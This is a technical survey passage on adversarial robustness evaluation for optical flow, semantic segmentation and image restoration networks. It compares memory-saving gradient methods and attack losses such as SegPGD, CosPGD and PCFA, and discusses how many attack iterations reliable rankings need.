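If even one image does not fit in GPU memory, researchers have to use a larger GPU, change the method or go without a result. Bargatin and colleagues' comparison has no running time for FlowFormer at 1920 × 1080 because it did not fit in memory. Larger GPUs can also run out of memory. In *Efficient All-Pairs Correlation Volume Sampling for Optical Flow Estimation*, Briedis, Gross and Schroers (2025) could not run the default version of RAFT on frames 4,096 pixels wide with 80 GB of memory. At that size the correlation volume alone takes about 48 GB, not counting its smaller copies, and they were running only prediction, without a backward pass. Dropping every model that doesn't fit also biases a benchmark's selection, because the largest architectures are the most likely to be missing.

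### Saving memory without changing the gradient

The most general remedy is recomputation, often called gradient checkpointing. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, showed that a network with n layers can get by with memory of order √n for about one extra forward pass. Suppose that a network has 100 layers of equal size:

1. Divide the layers into 10 segments of 10.
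2. Run the forward pass and store only the input of each segment.
3. For the backward pass, start with the last segment. Run it forward again from its stored input, this time keeping all 10 intermediate results.
4. Compute the gradient back through that segment, then discard its intermediate results.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier segment.

At any moment the GPU holds about 10 segment inputs and 10 results from the current segment, or 20 arrays instead of 100. Chen and colleagues used this method to cut the memory for training a 1,000-layer residual network from 48 GB to 7 GB. They also describe an extreme version that, for a network of n layers, needs memory of order log n but extra forward computation of order n log n.

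An extra forward pass slows attacks proportionally more than training. It adds about one-third to the arithmetic of a training step but about half to that of an attack iteration, which has less to compute. An attack that would take 10 hours then takes about 15, unless the saved memory allows larger batches that recover some of the time.

For a model that runs the same network over many steps, each step is a natural segment. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) used recomputation to attack diffusion models that remove noise from speech. Memory use became almost independent of the number of steps, and the paper reports roughly twice the computation. That is more than one additional forward pass should add by the count above, and the paper gives no breakdown.

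Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, applied the same idea to defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it. The forward pass saves the image after each denoising step, together with the random noise used in that step, and moves the saved images to the computer's main memory. The backward pass retrieves them one at a time and recomputes the step that followed. It reuses the saved noise because fresh noise would produce a different path, and the result would not be the gradient of the original run. Memory use still grows with the number of steps, but slowly. At 512 × 512 pixels, each saved image takes about 3 MB, so 100 steps need about 315 MB outside the GPU.

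Recomputation between layers can't shrink a single array that is too large by itself, such as RAFT's correlation volume. Teed and Deng describe an alternative that calculates each correlation only when an update looks it up. The result is mathematically the same, but memory grows with the number of pixels instead of its square. On frames 2,048 pixels wide, Briedis and colleagues found that this reduced memory from 8.78 to 4.08 GiB, but a prediction took 0.89 seconds. Their own method used the same 4.08 GiB and took 0.25 seconds. RAFT looks up only about 1.6% of the volume's entries on Sintel, so their method calculates small blocks around those entries. They implemented only the forward pass and left the backward pass to future work, so a white-box attack can't use the method yet.

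### Shortcuts that can weaken the attack

Sixteen-bit numbers take half the memory of 32-bit ones, but they round the gradient, sometimes to zero. The risk is greatest when the loss is averaged over all pixels. In a 1280 × 720 image, each pixel's loss contributes about one millionth of the average, and the common 16-bit format turns values much below 0.00000006 into zero. Where the gradient becomes zero, its sign is also zero, so PGD leaves that input value unchanged. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass prevents much of this rounding to zero and doesn't alter the signs. Some parts of a network may also need full precision. *RAFT-DVC* uses 16-bit numbers for most of its computation but keeps its largest array, the correlation volume, in 32-bit, so that array takes as much memory as before.

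Tiling cuts the image into pieces and processes them separately, so peak memory depends on tile size. If the network under test also works on tiles, as some segmentation and flow methods do for large images, the gradients from all the tiles add up to the exact gradient. If it normally processes the whole image at once, an attack on tiles misses any effect a pixel has on the output in other tiles. Bargatin and colleagues note that tiling deprives flow networks of information about the overall motion. Tiling can also be slow. CroCo-Flow, which uses tiles, needed only 2.01 GB in their test but took 6.5 seconds per prediction, against 0.56 for RAFT, although the two networks differ in other ways.

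An attack on a recurrent network can save memory by computing the gradient through only the last few updates. If it uses the last four of RAFT's 32 updates, the GPU stores intermediate results for only those four. The gradient still includes how the images affect those updates through the features and the correlation volume. It leaves out the images' effect through the internal state passed on from earlier updates, so it can point in a worse direction.

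Implicit differentiation avoids storing the updates by treating the final state z as a fixed point, one that another update would leave unchanged: z = F(z, x). If J is the derivative of F with respect to z, and g is the gradient of the loss at z, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Run the updates forward until z stops changing, without storing intermediate results.
2. Run one more update and store its results.
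3. Start with u = g and repeatedly replace u by g + Jᵀu until u stops changing. Each repetition takes one backward pass through the stored update.
4. Pass u back through the same update to the image x, and from there get the input gradient.

With implicit differentiation, memory no longer depends on the number of updates. The gradient is exact if both z and u have converged. Teed and Deng trained RAFT so that its updates approach a fixed point, and they compare it to deep equilibrium models, which solve for the fixed point directly. But RAFT stops after a set number of updates, and its accuracy on Sintel still improves slightly after 32. Implicit differentiation therefore only approximates the gradient of the network as people run it, and the approximation may be close for some frame pairs and poor for others.

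### What approximate gradients did to reported robustness

An attack that uses an approximate gradient can still be tested on the full network. Any failure it finds there is real, but it may miss failures that it would have found with a more accurate gradient.

Du and colleagues' results suggest how many failures an attack can miss in this way. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by a diffusion defence, with ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. The defence uses random noise, so its results can vary from run to run. They therefore scored the finished adversarial images both with a single cleaning run and with 50 runs combined. The table compares their exact-gradient attack with two earlier ones.

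| Attack | Source of the result | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, 1 cleaning run | Du and colleagues | 45.69% |
| Exact gradient, 50 cleaning runs | Du and colleagues | 42.75% |
| *DiffAttack*, 1 cleaning run | Repeated by Du and colleagues | 55.49% |
| *DiffAttack*, 50 cleaning runs | Repeated by Du and colleagues | 61.57% |
| *DiffAttack* | Original paper | 46.88% |
| Adjoint method | Original paper on the defence | 70.64% |

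The adjoint method saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process instead of storing the steps. Its gradient would be exact for an ideal continuous process, but a real sampler takes a finite number of steps, so the adjoint gradient can differ from the sampler's exact gradient. The defence's accuracy was 25 to 28 percentage points lower under an attack using the exact gradient than under the adjoint attack. The gradient may not explain the whole gap, because the adjoint figure comes from another paper and the attacks may have differed in other settings.

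*DiffAttack* also saves memory by working through the process in segments. Du and colleagues attribute its weaker results to its loss, which adds a term for how badly the diffusion model reconstructs the image. The original *DiffAttack* figure is within about one percentage point of their own result with one cleaning run. How a random defence is scored can evidently matter as much as the attack, and saving memory by using segments does not in itself make an attack weak.

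Du and colleagues found an even more fragile defence, which cleans images with an energy-based model. This network assigns low values to realistic images, which guides the cleaning towards them. The defence's accuracy was 85.69% without an attack and 6.08% under the exact-gradient attack, with 50 cleaning runs in both cases. The researchers write that earlier attacks, which used fewer steps or a simpler substitute for the backward pass, had given a false impression of security.

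Exact gradients don't guarantee a strong attack either. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, gradients through a long chain of denoising steps may shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. All of Du and colleagues' figures above are for classifying 32 × 32 images, where recomputation takes relatively little compute. Restoration with a diffusion model involves the same kind of long chain at much higher resolution, so there is more reason to approximate the gradient, but the size of the resulting error could be quite different. Computing the exact gradient on a few images, with recomputation, would be a practical way to check.

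## Attack losses designed to need fewer iterations

A benchmark can also save computation by using an attack that degrades the network's predictions more with each iteration. SegPGD and CosPGD try to do this by giving less weight to pixels that the network already gets wrong. Their iterations take about as long as PGD's, so matching PGD's result in a tenth of the iterations would take roughly a tenth of the time, apart from fixed overhead.

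### Why plain PGD wastes iterations

For segmentation, PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, which at a single pixel is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. With two classes, the slope of this loss with respect to the difference between the class scores has size 1 − p. The slope is therefore 0.1 at a correct pixel with p = 0.9 and 0.99 at a badly wrong one with p = 0.01. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) show in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that, for any number of classes K, the squared length of the gradient at a pixel lies between K/(K−1) · (1−p)² and (1−p)² + (1−p). Both bounds grow as p falls towards zero.

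This does no harm in image classification, because each image has only one prediction and the attack has succeeded once that prediction is wrong. In segmentation, all the pixels share one perturbation, and each input value influences the predictions at many pixels. A change that helps flip the prediction at one pixel may undo the attack's effect at another. Which effect prevails depends on the sum of the gradients, and the pixels that are already wrong contribute the most to that sum.

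In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked a PSPNet that had been adversarially trained, meaning its training had included attacked images. Misclassified pixels accounted for most of the total loss during the attack, so Gu and colleagues measure an attack's progress by the share of misclassified pixels instead of the loss.

### How SegPGD and CosPGD weight the pixels

SegPGD sorts the pixels into correct and wrong ones afresh at every iteration. At iteration t of T, it maximises

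(1 − λ) · (sum of losses at correct pixels) + λ · (sum of losses at wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

The rest of the update is the same as in PGD. In a run of 20 iterations, λ starts at 0, reaches 0.25 at the eleventh iteration and ends at 0.475. The attack therefore starts by using only the correctly classified pixels and ends by weighting both groups almost equally.

Gu and colleagues found that ignoring wrong pixels throughout the attack (λ = 0) works less well than raising λ linearly from 0 to about one half, because pixels that the attack has already flipped can become correct again once the loss ignores them. Small fixed values of λ have a similar problem. Two schedules that raise λ over the same range along a curve worked about as well as the linear one.

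The change makes a clear difference on networks that resist attacks. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet against three-iteration PGD, then attacked it on PASCAL VOC. 100 iterations of PGD reduced its mIoU to 13.89%, and 100 iterations of SegPGD reduced it to 9.67%. The change also helps single-step attacks. On an ordinary PSPNet, FGSM reduced mIoU to 36.76%, and the same step computed only from correctly classified pixels reduced it to 30.80%.

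CosPGD replaces the two groups with a weight that changes smoothly. Each iteration of the untargeted version works as follows:

1. Run the image forward and use softmax to turn the class scores at each pixel into probabilities.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between these probabilities and the true answer, written as a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. This equals p divided by the length of the probability vector, so it is near 1 where the network is confident and right, and near 0 where it is confident and wrong.
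3. Multiply the loss at each pixel by its cosine similarity and add up the results.
4. Take a signed gradient step, project and clip, as in PGD.

The targeted version works like targeted PGD, but it weights each pixel's loss by 1 minus the cosine similarity between the prediction and the target, so pixels still far from the target count the most.

Agnihotri and colleagues argue that a smooth weight also makes the attack more stable, because SegPGD's weight jumps whenever a pixel's prediction changes between correct and wrong. In their measurements on DeepLabV3, the gradient changed sign less often between iterations with CosPGD than with PGD or SegPGD.

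### An example with two pixels

Suppose a two-class network classifies output pixel A correctly, with p = 0.80, and output pixel B incorrectly, with p = 0.05. Suppose also that raising one input value pushes A towards the wrong class and B towards the right one, changing the class scores by the same amount at both pixels. The slopes of the loss with respect to this input value are then +0.20 at A and −0.95 at B.

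| Attack | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weighted sum of slopes | Input value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 1 | 0.20 − 0.95 = −0.75 | goes down |
| SegPGD, iteration 1 of 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 − 0 = +0.20 | goes up |
| SegPGD, iteration 11 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 − 0.24 = −0.09 | goes down |
| CosPGD | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.19 − 0.05 = +0.14 | goes up |

PGD lowers the input value, which makes A more securely correct and B even more wrong. The loss rises, but neither prediction changes. CosPGD raises the value, which makes A less securely correct. SegPGD also raises it at first, but its schedule gives B more and more weight, so it would start lowering the value at the eighth iteration if the two probabilities did not change.

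CosPGD doesn't need a schedule to stop B from recovering, because B regains influence before it is classified correctly. If B's probability for the true class rises from 0.05 to 0.30, its weight rises from 0.05 to 0.39 and its weighted slope from 0.05 to 0.28.

The example treats CosPGD's weight as a constant in computing the gradient. The published formula places the weight inside the gradient, so a literal reading would differentiate the weight too. The product of weight and loss at B is 0.16 when p = 0.05 and 0.47 when p = 0.30. Maximising this product would therefore push B back towards the right class, and holding the weight fixed avoids this.

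### The saving on segmentation

Agnihotri and colleagues compared the three attacks on PASCAL VOC 2012 with ε of about 8/255 and a step size of 0.01. The table gives the mIoU that remained, in percent, for two networks without adversarial training:

| Network and attack | 3 iterations | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, PGD | 10.69 | 8.00 | 7.02 | 6.84 | 6.79 | 7.01 |
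| DeepLabV3, SegPGD | 6.76 | 4.86 | 3.84 | 3.31 | 2.69 | 2.15 |
| DeepLabV3, CosPGD | 4.44 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| PSPNet, PGD | 13.79 | 7.59 | 5.44 | 4.48 | 3.80 | 3.72 |
| PSPNet, SegPGD | 9.19 | 4.70 | 2.72 | 1.82 | 1.30 | 0.83 |
| PSPNet, CosPGD | 7.03 | 2.15 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |

On DeepLabV3, five iterations of CosPGD do more damage than 100 of SegPGD or PGD. The advantage is smaller on PSPNet and UNet, where CosPGD needs between five and ten iterations to match 100 of SegPGD. On UNet, CosPGD leaves 3.71% after five iterations and 0.61% after ten, compared with 1.55% for SegPGD after 100. Those ten iterations of CosPGD took 54 minutes. Linear extrapolation from shorter SegPGD runs gives an estimate of about 6 hours 20 minutes for 100 iterations on the same type of GPU.

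CosPGD also needed fewer iterations than SegPGD on ADE20K, a harder dataset with 150 classes. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked a SegFormer network on it with a smaller perturbation, ε = 2/255. Ten iterations of CosPGD lowered the mIoU to 2.18%, and 100 iterations of SegPGD lowered it to 2.19%. Under an ℓ2 constraint, DeepLabV3 kept more of its accuracy and the reduction in iterations was smaller. Its mIoU fell to 14.35% after 20 iterations of CosPGD and to 14.77% after 100 iterations of SegPGD.

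All these networks fail almost completely under ℓ∞ attacks. The difference between 2% and 0.1% mIoU matters for comparing attacks, but either figure shows that a network is unsafe. A faster attack is more useful on networks that take more iterations to break, because a weak attack could easily overstate their robustness.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested one such network, a UPerNet that Croce and colleagues had adversarially trained. Both attacks used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size when progress stalls. The remaining mIoU, in percent:

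| Iterations | CosPGD, ε = 8/255 | SegPGD, ε = 8/255 | CosPGD, ε = 12/255 | SegPGD, ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.73 | 44.46 | 21.51 | 22.17 |
| 20 | 41.94 | 42.46 | 16.27 | 17.89 |
| 30 | 40.90 | 41.71 | 14.79 | 16.11 |
| 50 | 40.77 | 40.46 | 13.74 | 13.98 |
| 100 | 39.99 | 39.47 | 12.67 | 12.78 |
| 300 | 39.52 | 38.69 | 12.66 | 11.27 |

At ε = 12/255, CosPGD does about as much damage in 20 iterations as SegPGD does in 30. That saves about a third of the iterations, far less than a factor of ten or twenty. After 300 iterations, SegPGD is ahead at both sizes. Agnihotri and colleagues expected CosPGD to lose its lead in long runs, since they designed it to make fast progress early. At ε = 4/255, which the network had seen in training, all the attacks leave about 64% from the tenth iteration on, so a faster attack could save almost no iterations.

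### Independent tests and newer losses

Croce and colleagues had obtained much less favourable results for CosPGD. They ran CosPGD and SegPGD for 300 iterations in 18 settings, on networks with and without adversarial training, and CosPGD was never the stronger attack. On their own UPerNet at ε = 12/255, CosPGD reduced mIoU to 26.4% and SegPGD reduced it to 15.8%.

The cause may be a small difference in how the code normalises the class scores, which CosPGD does before computing the cosine similarity. Agnihotri and colleagues ran two versions in Croce and colleagues' test suite. One used softmax, which converts the class scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the other used a sigmoid, which rescales each score separately. After 300 iterations at ε = 12/255, the softmax version left 12.66% and the sigmoid version 21.09%. Agnihotri and colleagues label only the softmax version as their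 own.

A later test supports this explanation. *TsallisPGD* attacked a UPerNet trained by Croce and colleagues' method, again with 300 iterations and ε = 12/255. CosPGD left 12.6% and SegPGD 11.6%, both close to Agnihotri and colleagues' figures for softmax CosPGD and SegPGD. The very poor 2023 result therefore probably reflects the sigmoid version rather than the cosine weight in general.

In the *TsallisPGD* test, CosPGD was stronger than SegPGD, leaving a lower mIoU, in 14 of the 21 settings, weaker in six, and tied in one. The six settings where it was weaker all used networks trained by Croce and colleagues' method. PGD with plain cross-entropy had the worst average rank of the six attacks tested. Both independent comparisons measured strength after 300 iterations, so they don't test the claim that CosPGD gets most of its effect in the first five or ten.

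*TsallisPGD* also proposes its own loss, (1 − p^(1−q))/(1 − q), with an adjustable parameter q. The loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient at each pixel by a weight of p^(1−q). As q approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0, the weight is p, which is close to CosPGD's weight of p divided by the Euclidean length of the probability vector. Lower values of q concentrate the attack on pixels where the network is confident and correct.

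No single q was best for every network and ε. The attack therefore moves q from −2 to 1 during each run, which shifts the focus from correctly classified pixels to all pixels, as SegPGD's schedule does. It had the best average rank for mIoU, 1.57 (1 is the best possible), against 2.57 for CosPGD. The schedule was chosen from six candidates using validation images from the same datasets, which gave the attack a small advantage over the older attacks, whose settings were fixed.

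Croce and colleagues' masked cross-entropy drops misclassified pixels from the loss, which is the λ = 0 setting that Gu and colleagues had rejected. In the *TsallisPGD* test, it beat SegPGD on the UPerNet at ε = 12/255, with 10.1% against 11.6% (lower is stronger). One possible reason is that APGD's shrinking steps make flipped pixels less likely to return to the correct class. At ε = 4/255, masked cross-entropy was weaker than SegPGD, with 65.8% against 64.7%.

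The other new loss from Croce and colleagues, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true answer. It needs no mask because its gradient shrinks to zero as p does, so badly wrong pixels lose their influence. Croce and colleagues point out that this would be a serious fault in image classification, where an attack would have no gradient left to change a confidently wrong prediction.

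The best weighting therefore depends on the network and on ε. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a larger set of attacks. A cosine-weighted attack tended to be the best single attack on normally trained networks, while Croce and colleagues' attacks did better on more robust ones.

SegPGD and CosPGD have become common baselines. *FSPGD* (2025), which proposes an attack that transfers between segmentation networks, compares against both. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) calls CosPGD the unified state of the art for pixel-wise prediction tasks, but the results for optical flow and image restoration only partly support that claim.

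### PCFA, an attack built for optical flow

*A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) introduces PCFA, a strong attack designed to find the most destructive perturbation of a given size, rather than to be fast. PCFA changes both video frames so that the network's prediction moves towards a chosen target flow, which is either zero motion everywhere or the reverse of the network's original prediction.

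PCFA limits the joint ℓ2 norm of the two perturbations to ε₂ · √(2IC), where I is the number of pixels in a frame and C is the number of colour channels. The square root makes ε₂ comparable across image sizes. Setting ε₂ to 0.005 allows a typical change of 0.5% of the brightness range per colour value. For two KITTI frames of 1248 × 376 pixels, this limits the joint norm to about 8.4.

The attack doesn't project the perturbation back after each step as PGD does. It solves the following problem for each pair of frames:

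1. Describe each attacked frame by a free variable w, so that the frame equals ½(tanh(w) + 1). The result always lies between 0 and 1, whatever w is, so the attack never has to clip a pixel. This is the change of variables.
2. Run the attacked frames through the network and compute the distance between the predicted flow and the target flow.
3. Add a penalty if the perturbation exceeds the ℓ2 limit. The penalty is zero within the limit and carries a large factor outside it.
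4. Use the gradient of this total to update w with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from earlier gradients. Repeat for 20 steps.

One L-BFGS step can take several gradient evaluations, so 20 steps of PCFA may cost more than 20 iterations of PGD.

Schmalfuss and colleagues tested which choices matter by attacking RAFT on KITTI with zero motion as the target and ε₂ = 0.005. The attack worked best with the average end-point error as its loss and the change of variables, which brought the prediction to within 3.54 pixels of the target. With clipping instead of the change of variables, the distance was 3.76 pixels. The mean squared error left 7.46 pixels even with the change of variables. Cosine similarity, which earlier flow attacks had used as their loss, compares only the directions of the flow vectors. Zero motion has no direction, so the perturbation never moved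 from its starting value and the prediction stayed 32.37 pixels from the target.

Schmalfuss and colleagues also compared PCFA with I-FGSM, a simpler attack that takes signed steps of fixed size. PCFA came closer to the target on all five networks and at every perturbation size. But I-FGSM had only ten steps, and they were designed for an ℓ∞ constraint, while the comparison measured the ℓ2 norm. PCFA was therefore the stronger attack as used, but the comparison doesn't show that it is more efficient.

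### The saving on optical flow

Agnihotri and colleagues ran targeted versions of PGD and CosPGD on RAFT under an ℓ∞ constraint, with zero motion as the target. The table gives the end-point error, in pixels, between the attacked prediction and the target, so a lower value means a stronger attack. The Sintel columns show results on the dataset's "final" rendering, which includes effects such as motion blur.

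| Iterations | KITTI 2015, PGD | KITTI 2015, CosPGD | Sintel final, PGD | Sintel final, CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

On KITTI, CosPGD gets closer to the target in 20 iterations than PGD does in 40. On Sintel, it matches PGD's 40-iteration result in ten, because PGD stops improving after about 20. After three or five iterations on KITTI, CosPGD leads by only 0.1 pixels, so switching to it gains almost nothing for a researcher who can run only a few iterations on a flow network. On segmentation, CosPGD was already far ahead after five iterations.

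CosPGD's advantage disappears in untargeted attacks. When the only aim was to make RAFT's predictions on KITTI worse, PGD and CosPGD produced very similar end-point errors at every number of iterations. CosPGD also left a smaller share of pixels above KITTI's error threshold, which makes it the weaker attack by that measure. Agnihotri and colleagues infer from this that CosPGD makes moderate changes over a larger area.

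They also compared CosPGD with PCFA in a targeted setting with an ℓ2 constraint and 20 steps. The two attacks performed similarly across four networks (RAFT, GMA, PWCNet and SpyNet), both of PCFA's targets and three random seeds. With the zero target on KITTI, RAFT's prediction ended 29.09 pixels from the target under CosPGD and 29.17 under PCFA.

Both attacks moved RAFT's prediction by less than 4 pixels on average in this test, whereas the ℓ∞ version of CosPGD had moved it by 27 pixels after 40 iterations. Schmalfuss and colleagues' best setting for PCFA had brought RAFT's prediction to within 3.54 pixels of the target, although on other KITTI frames, so the two teams' settings must have differed in some important way. Because both attacks barely changed the prediction here, their tie is weak evidence that they would also tie at full strength.

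### The saving on image restoration

For deblurring, Agnihotri and colleagues ran untargeted ℓ∞ attacks against three networks on the GoPro dataset. NAFNet refines a simpler network that its developers call Baseline, and both were developed from the transformer Restormer. The second half of the table covers the same networks after adversarial training with FGSM. Each cell gives the PSNR in decibels under PGD and then under CosPGD, and a lower value means a stronger attack.

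| Network | 5 iterations | 10 iterations | 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 11.41 / 11.36 | 9.04 / 9.05 | 7.58 / 7.59 |
| Baseline | 10.15 / 10.15 | 8.71 / 8.71 | 7.85 / 7.85 |
| NAFNet | 10.27 / 8.67 | 8.66 / 6.68 | 5.95 / 5.81 |
| Restormer, adversarially trained | 24.50 / 24.49 | 23.50 / 23.48 | 21.58 / 21.58 |
| Baseline, adversarially trained | 15.47 / 15.47 | 13.75 / 13.75 | 12.24 / 12.25 |
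| NAFNet, adversarially trained | 15.76 / 17.33 | 13.91 / 14.68 | 12.73 / 12.30 |

CosPGD saves no iterations over PGD on Restormer or the Baseline network, with or without adversarial training. On NAFNet without adversarial training, it does as much damage in five iterations as PGD does in ten, but the difference between the attacks shrinks to 0.14 decibels after 20 iterations. On the adversarially trained NAFNet, CosPGD is the weaker attack at five and ten iterations. At 20 it lowers PSNR more than PGD does, but PGD still lowers structural similarity slightly more (to 0.386, against 0.405 for CosPGD). In a separate denoising test, the two attacks were about equally effective on both NAFNet and the Baseline network.

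NAFNet is thus the only restoration network on which the choice of loss made a visible difference, in both directions, but the SegPGD results are a reason for caution. A restored image has no correct and wrong pixels, so Agnihotri and colleagues adapted SegPGD by checking whether each restored value equals the true one. If the check uses unrounded numbers, almost no pixel will pass. SegPGD then gives every pixel the same weight, and since its step depends only on the sign of the gradient, it behaves like PGD without the first iteration. Yet SegPGD did better than PGD on NAFNet from five iterations on. Some of the differences on NAFNet may therefore come from the random starting points or from an unstable attack. We can't tell from the table, which has only one value per setting and no measure of spread.

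### How far a saving carries over

The differences between the tasks largely follow from how each score counts errors. In segmentation, raising the loss at a pixel that is already misclassified doesn't change the score. End-point error and PSNR keep getting worse as the error at a single pixel grows, so they count all the damage even if PGD concentrates it on a few pixels. Agnihotri and colleagues mention this as a limitation of CosPGD in untargeted attacks. In a targeted optical flow attack, a prediction that has reached the target can't get any closer, which may be why CosPGD again needs fewer iterations there.

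CosPGD's weight also works better for classes than for continuous values. For optical flow, the paper applies softmax to the two components of the flow vector, and softmax depends only on the difference between them. If the target is zero motion and the network predicts 5 pixels across and 5 down, softmax turns both vectors into (0.5, 0.5). The cosine similarity is then 1 and the targeted weight is 0, although the prediction is about 7 pixels off. A prediction of 5 across and 5 up has the same error but a weight of 0.29.

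In restoration, the weight hardly varies. If softmax runs over three colour values between 0 and 1, the cosine similarity of any two colours lies between 0.67 and 1. Any grey pixel gets the full weight against any grey target, even black against white. With such similar weights at every pixel, the attack is close to plain PGD, which fits the nearly identical results on Restormer and the Baseline network. A weight based on the size of the error might work better on both tasks, but it would be a different attack and need its own tests.

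The number of CosPGD iterations that is enough for an ordinary segmentation network is therefore a poor guide to how many are needed for other tasks, or even for segmentation networks that resist attacks. A benchmark that ran ten iterations of CosPGD on every task would reduce DeepLabV3 to less than 1% mIoU, but would leave the adversarially trained NAFNet with a higher PSNR than ten iterations of plain PGD would.

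## How many iterations a trustworthy result needs

An attack may miss the most damaging perturbation, so the mIoU or PSNR measured under attack is an upper bound on the worst-case value, while an error such as EPE is a lower bound. Stopping early loosens these bounds, since a longer search could find a more damaging perturbation.

Let r be a network's true worst-case score and m(T) the score that an attack reaches after T iterations. Then

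m(T) = r + g(T), with g(T) ≥ 0

The gap g(T) is the part of the score that the network owes to an incomplete search. If the attack keeps the most damaging perturbation it has found so far, the gap can only shrink as T grows. For two networks A and B, the measured difference is

m_A − m_B = (r_A − r_B) + (g_A − g_B)

A short attack ranks the networks correctly if it overestimates their scores by about the same amount, or if the true difference between the scores is large enough to outweigh the difference in these errors. Suppose A's true score is 12% and B's is 10%, but the attack makes slower progress on B. If it overestimates A's score by 1 point and B's by 6, the measured scores are 13% for A and 16% for B, which reverses their order.

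Nobody can measure the gap directly. A flat curve shows only that one particular attack has stopped making progress, not that the gap is small. On DeepLabV3, for example, PGD's curve is flat from the tenth iteration on, but at a far higher mIoU than CosPGD reaches.

The gap can also differ greatly between an ordinary network and one trained to resist attacks. Agnihotri and colleagues tested three versions of PSPNet on PASCAL VOC 2012 with ε = 8/255. All three came from Xu, Zhao and Jia, who had trained one without any defence, one with standard adversarial training (SAT) and one with their own method, DDC-AT. The table gives the remaining mIoU in percent under the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start, and under CosPGD:

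| Training | Clean | BIM, 2 iterations | BIM, 10 | CosPGD, 2 | CosPGD, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.90 | 18.90 | 4.14 | 9.11 | 0.13 |
| SAT | 74.78 | 69.89 | 20.67 | 64.68 | 17.05 |
| DDC-AT | 75.98 | 74.04 | 26.90 | 66.93 | 23.04 |

The DDC-AT network loses only two points of mIoU after two iterations of BIM, but 49 after ten. Two steps of 0.01 from the clean image can't reach the edge of the allowed region, which is about 0.031 away. The ordinary network collapses before that limit matters, so the short test overstates the defended network's robustness far more than that of the ordinary one. Under CosPGD, the DDC-AT network loses another 13 points between the sixth and tenth iterations, so its mIoU is still falling steeply when the test ends.

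Agnihotri and colleagues also found a fault in the attack code that Xu, Zhao and Jia had published. It treated pixel values as ranging from 0 to 1 when they ranged from 0 to 255. The robustness that Xu, Zhao and Jia had reported was therefore wrong, and running the attack for more iterations would not have corrected it.

### Rankings that reverse

The ranking of PSPNet and DeepLabV3 reverses with more iterations under SegPGD, as it does under PGD. After three iterations of SegPGD, PSPNet has the higher mIoU, at 9.19% against 6.76% for DeepLabV3. After five, DeepLabV3 is ahead, at 4.86% against 4.70%, and it stays ahead up to 100 iterations.

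In the results of Agnihotri and colleagues, PSPNet is ahead of DeepLabV3 after three iterations of CosPGD (7.03% against 4.44%) and after five (2.15% against 1.84%). DeepLabV3 leads only from the tenth iteration. This contradicts their claim that CosPGD ranks DeepLabV3 ahead even at low numbers of iterations, which they present as an advantage of their attack. CosPGD is the stronger attack, but on this pair it takes longer than SegPGD to reach the final order, because the ranking depends on how evenly an attack progresses on the two networks.

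In deblurring, CosPGD does find the lasting order sooner. It ranks NAFNet below the Baseline network after five iterations, while plain PGD at first gives the opposite result:

| PGD iterations | PSNR, NAFNet | PSNR, Baseline | SSIM, NAFNet | SSIM, Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.27 | 10.15 | 0.318 | 0.275 |
| 10 | 8.66 | 8.71 | 0.228 | 0.209 |
| 20 | 5.95 | 7.85 | 0.071 | 0.169 |

Agnihotri and colleagues place this reversal at 20 iterations. At ten iterations, NAFNet is already slightly behind the other network on PSNR but still ahead on structural similarity. The number of iterations needed to rank networks reliably can therefore depend on the score used.

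Even CosPGD needs more than ten iterations to rank Restormer against the Baseline network. Restormer leads after ten iterations, with 9.05 dB against 8.71, but trails after 20, with 7.59 against 7.85. PGD gives nearly the same figures. Over the last ten iterations, Restormer loses about 1.5 dB and the Baseline network 0.9, so neither score has leveled off when the test ends.

A very weak attack tends to reproduce the ranking on clean images, since an attack with no effect would reproduce it exactly. PSPNet and NAFNet, which lead early on, have slightly better clean scores than the networks that later overtake them. Clean scores can't fully explain the early leads, because Restormer has a lower clean PSNR than the Baseline network and still leads for the first ten iterations.

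The same thing happens among networks that have all had adversarial training. Agnihotri and colleagues trained DeepLabV3 against three different attacks, then tested each version with CosPGD:

| Trained against | 3 iterations | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 20.56 | 13.87 | 13.38 | 13.07 |
| SegPGD | 21.87 | 13.91 | 13.19 | 12.78 |
| CosPGD | 22.14 | 14.18 | 13.48 | 13.05 |

After three attack iterations, the PGD-trained version looks the weakest by more than a point of mIoU, but after 100 it is level with the best. The remaining differences are small enough that random starting points could explain them, so the longer attack mainly shows that the early differences were unreliable.

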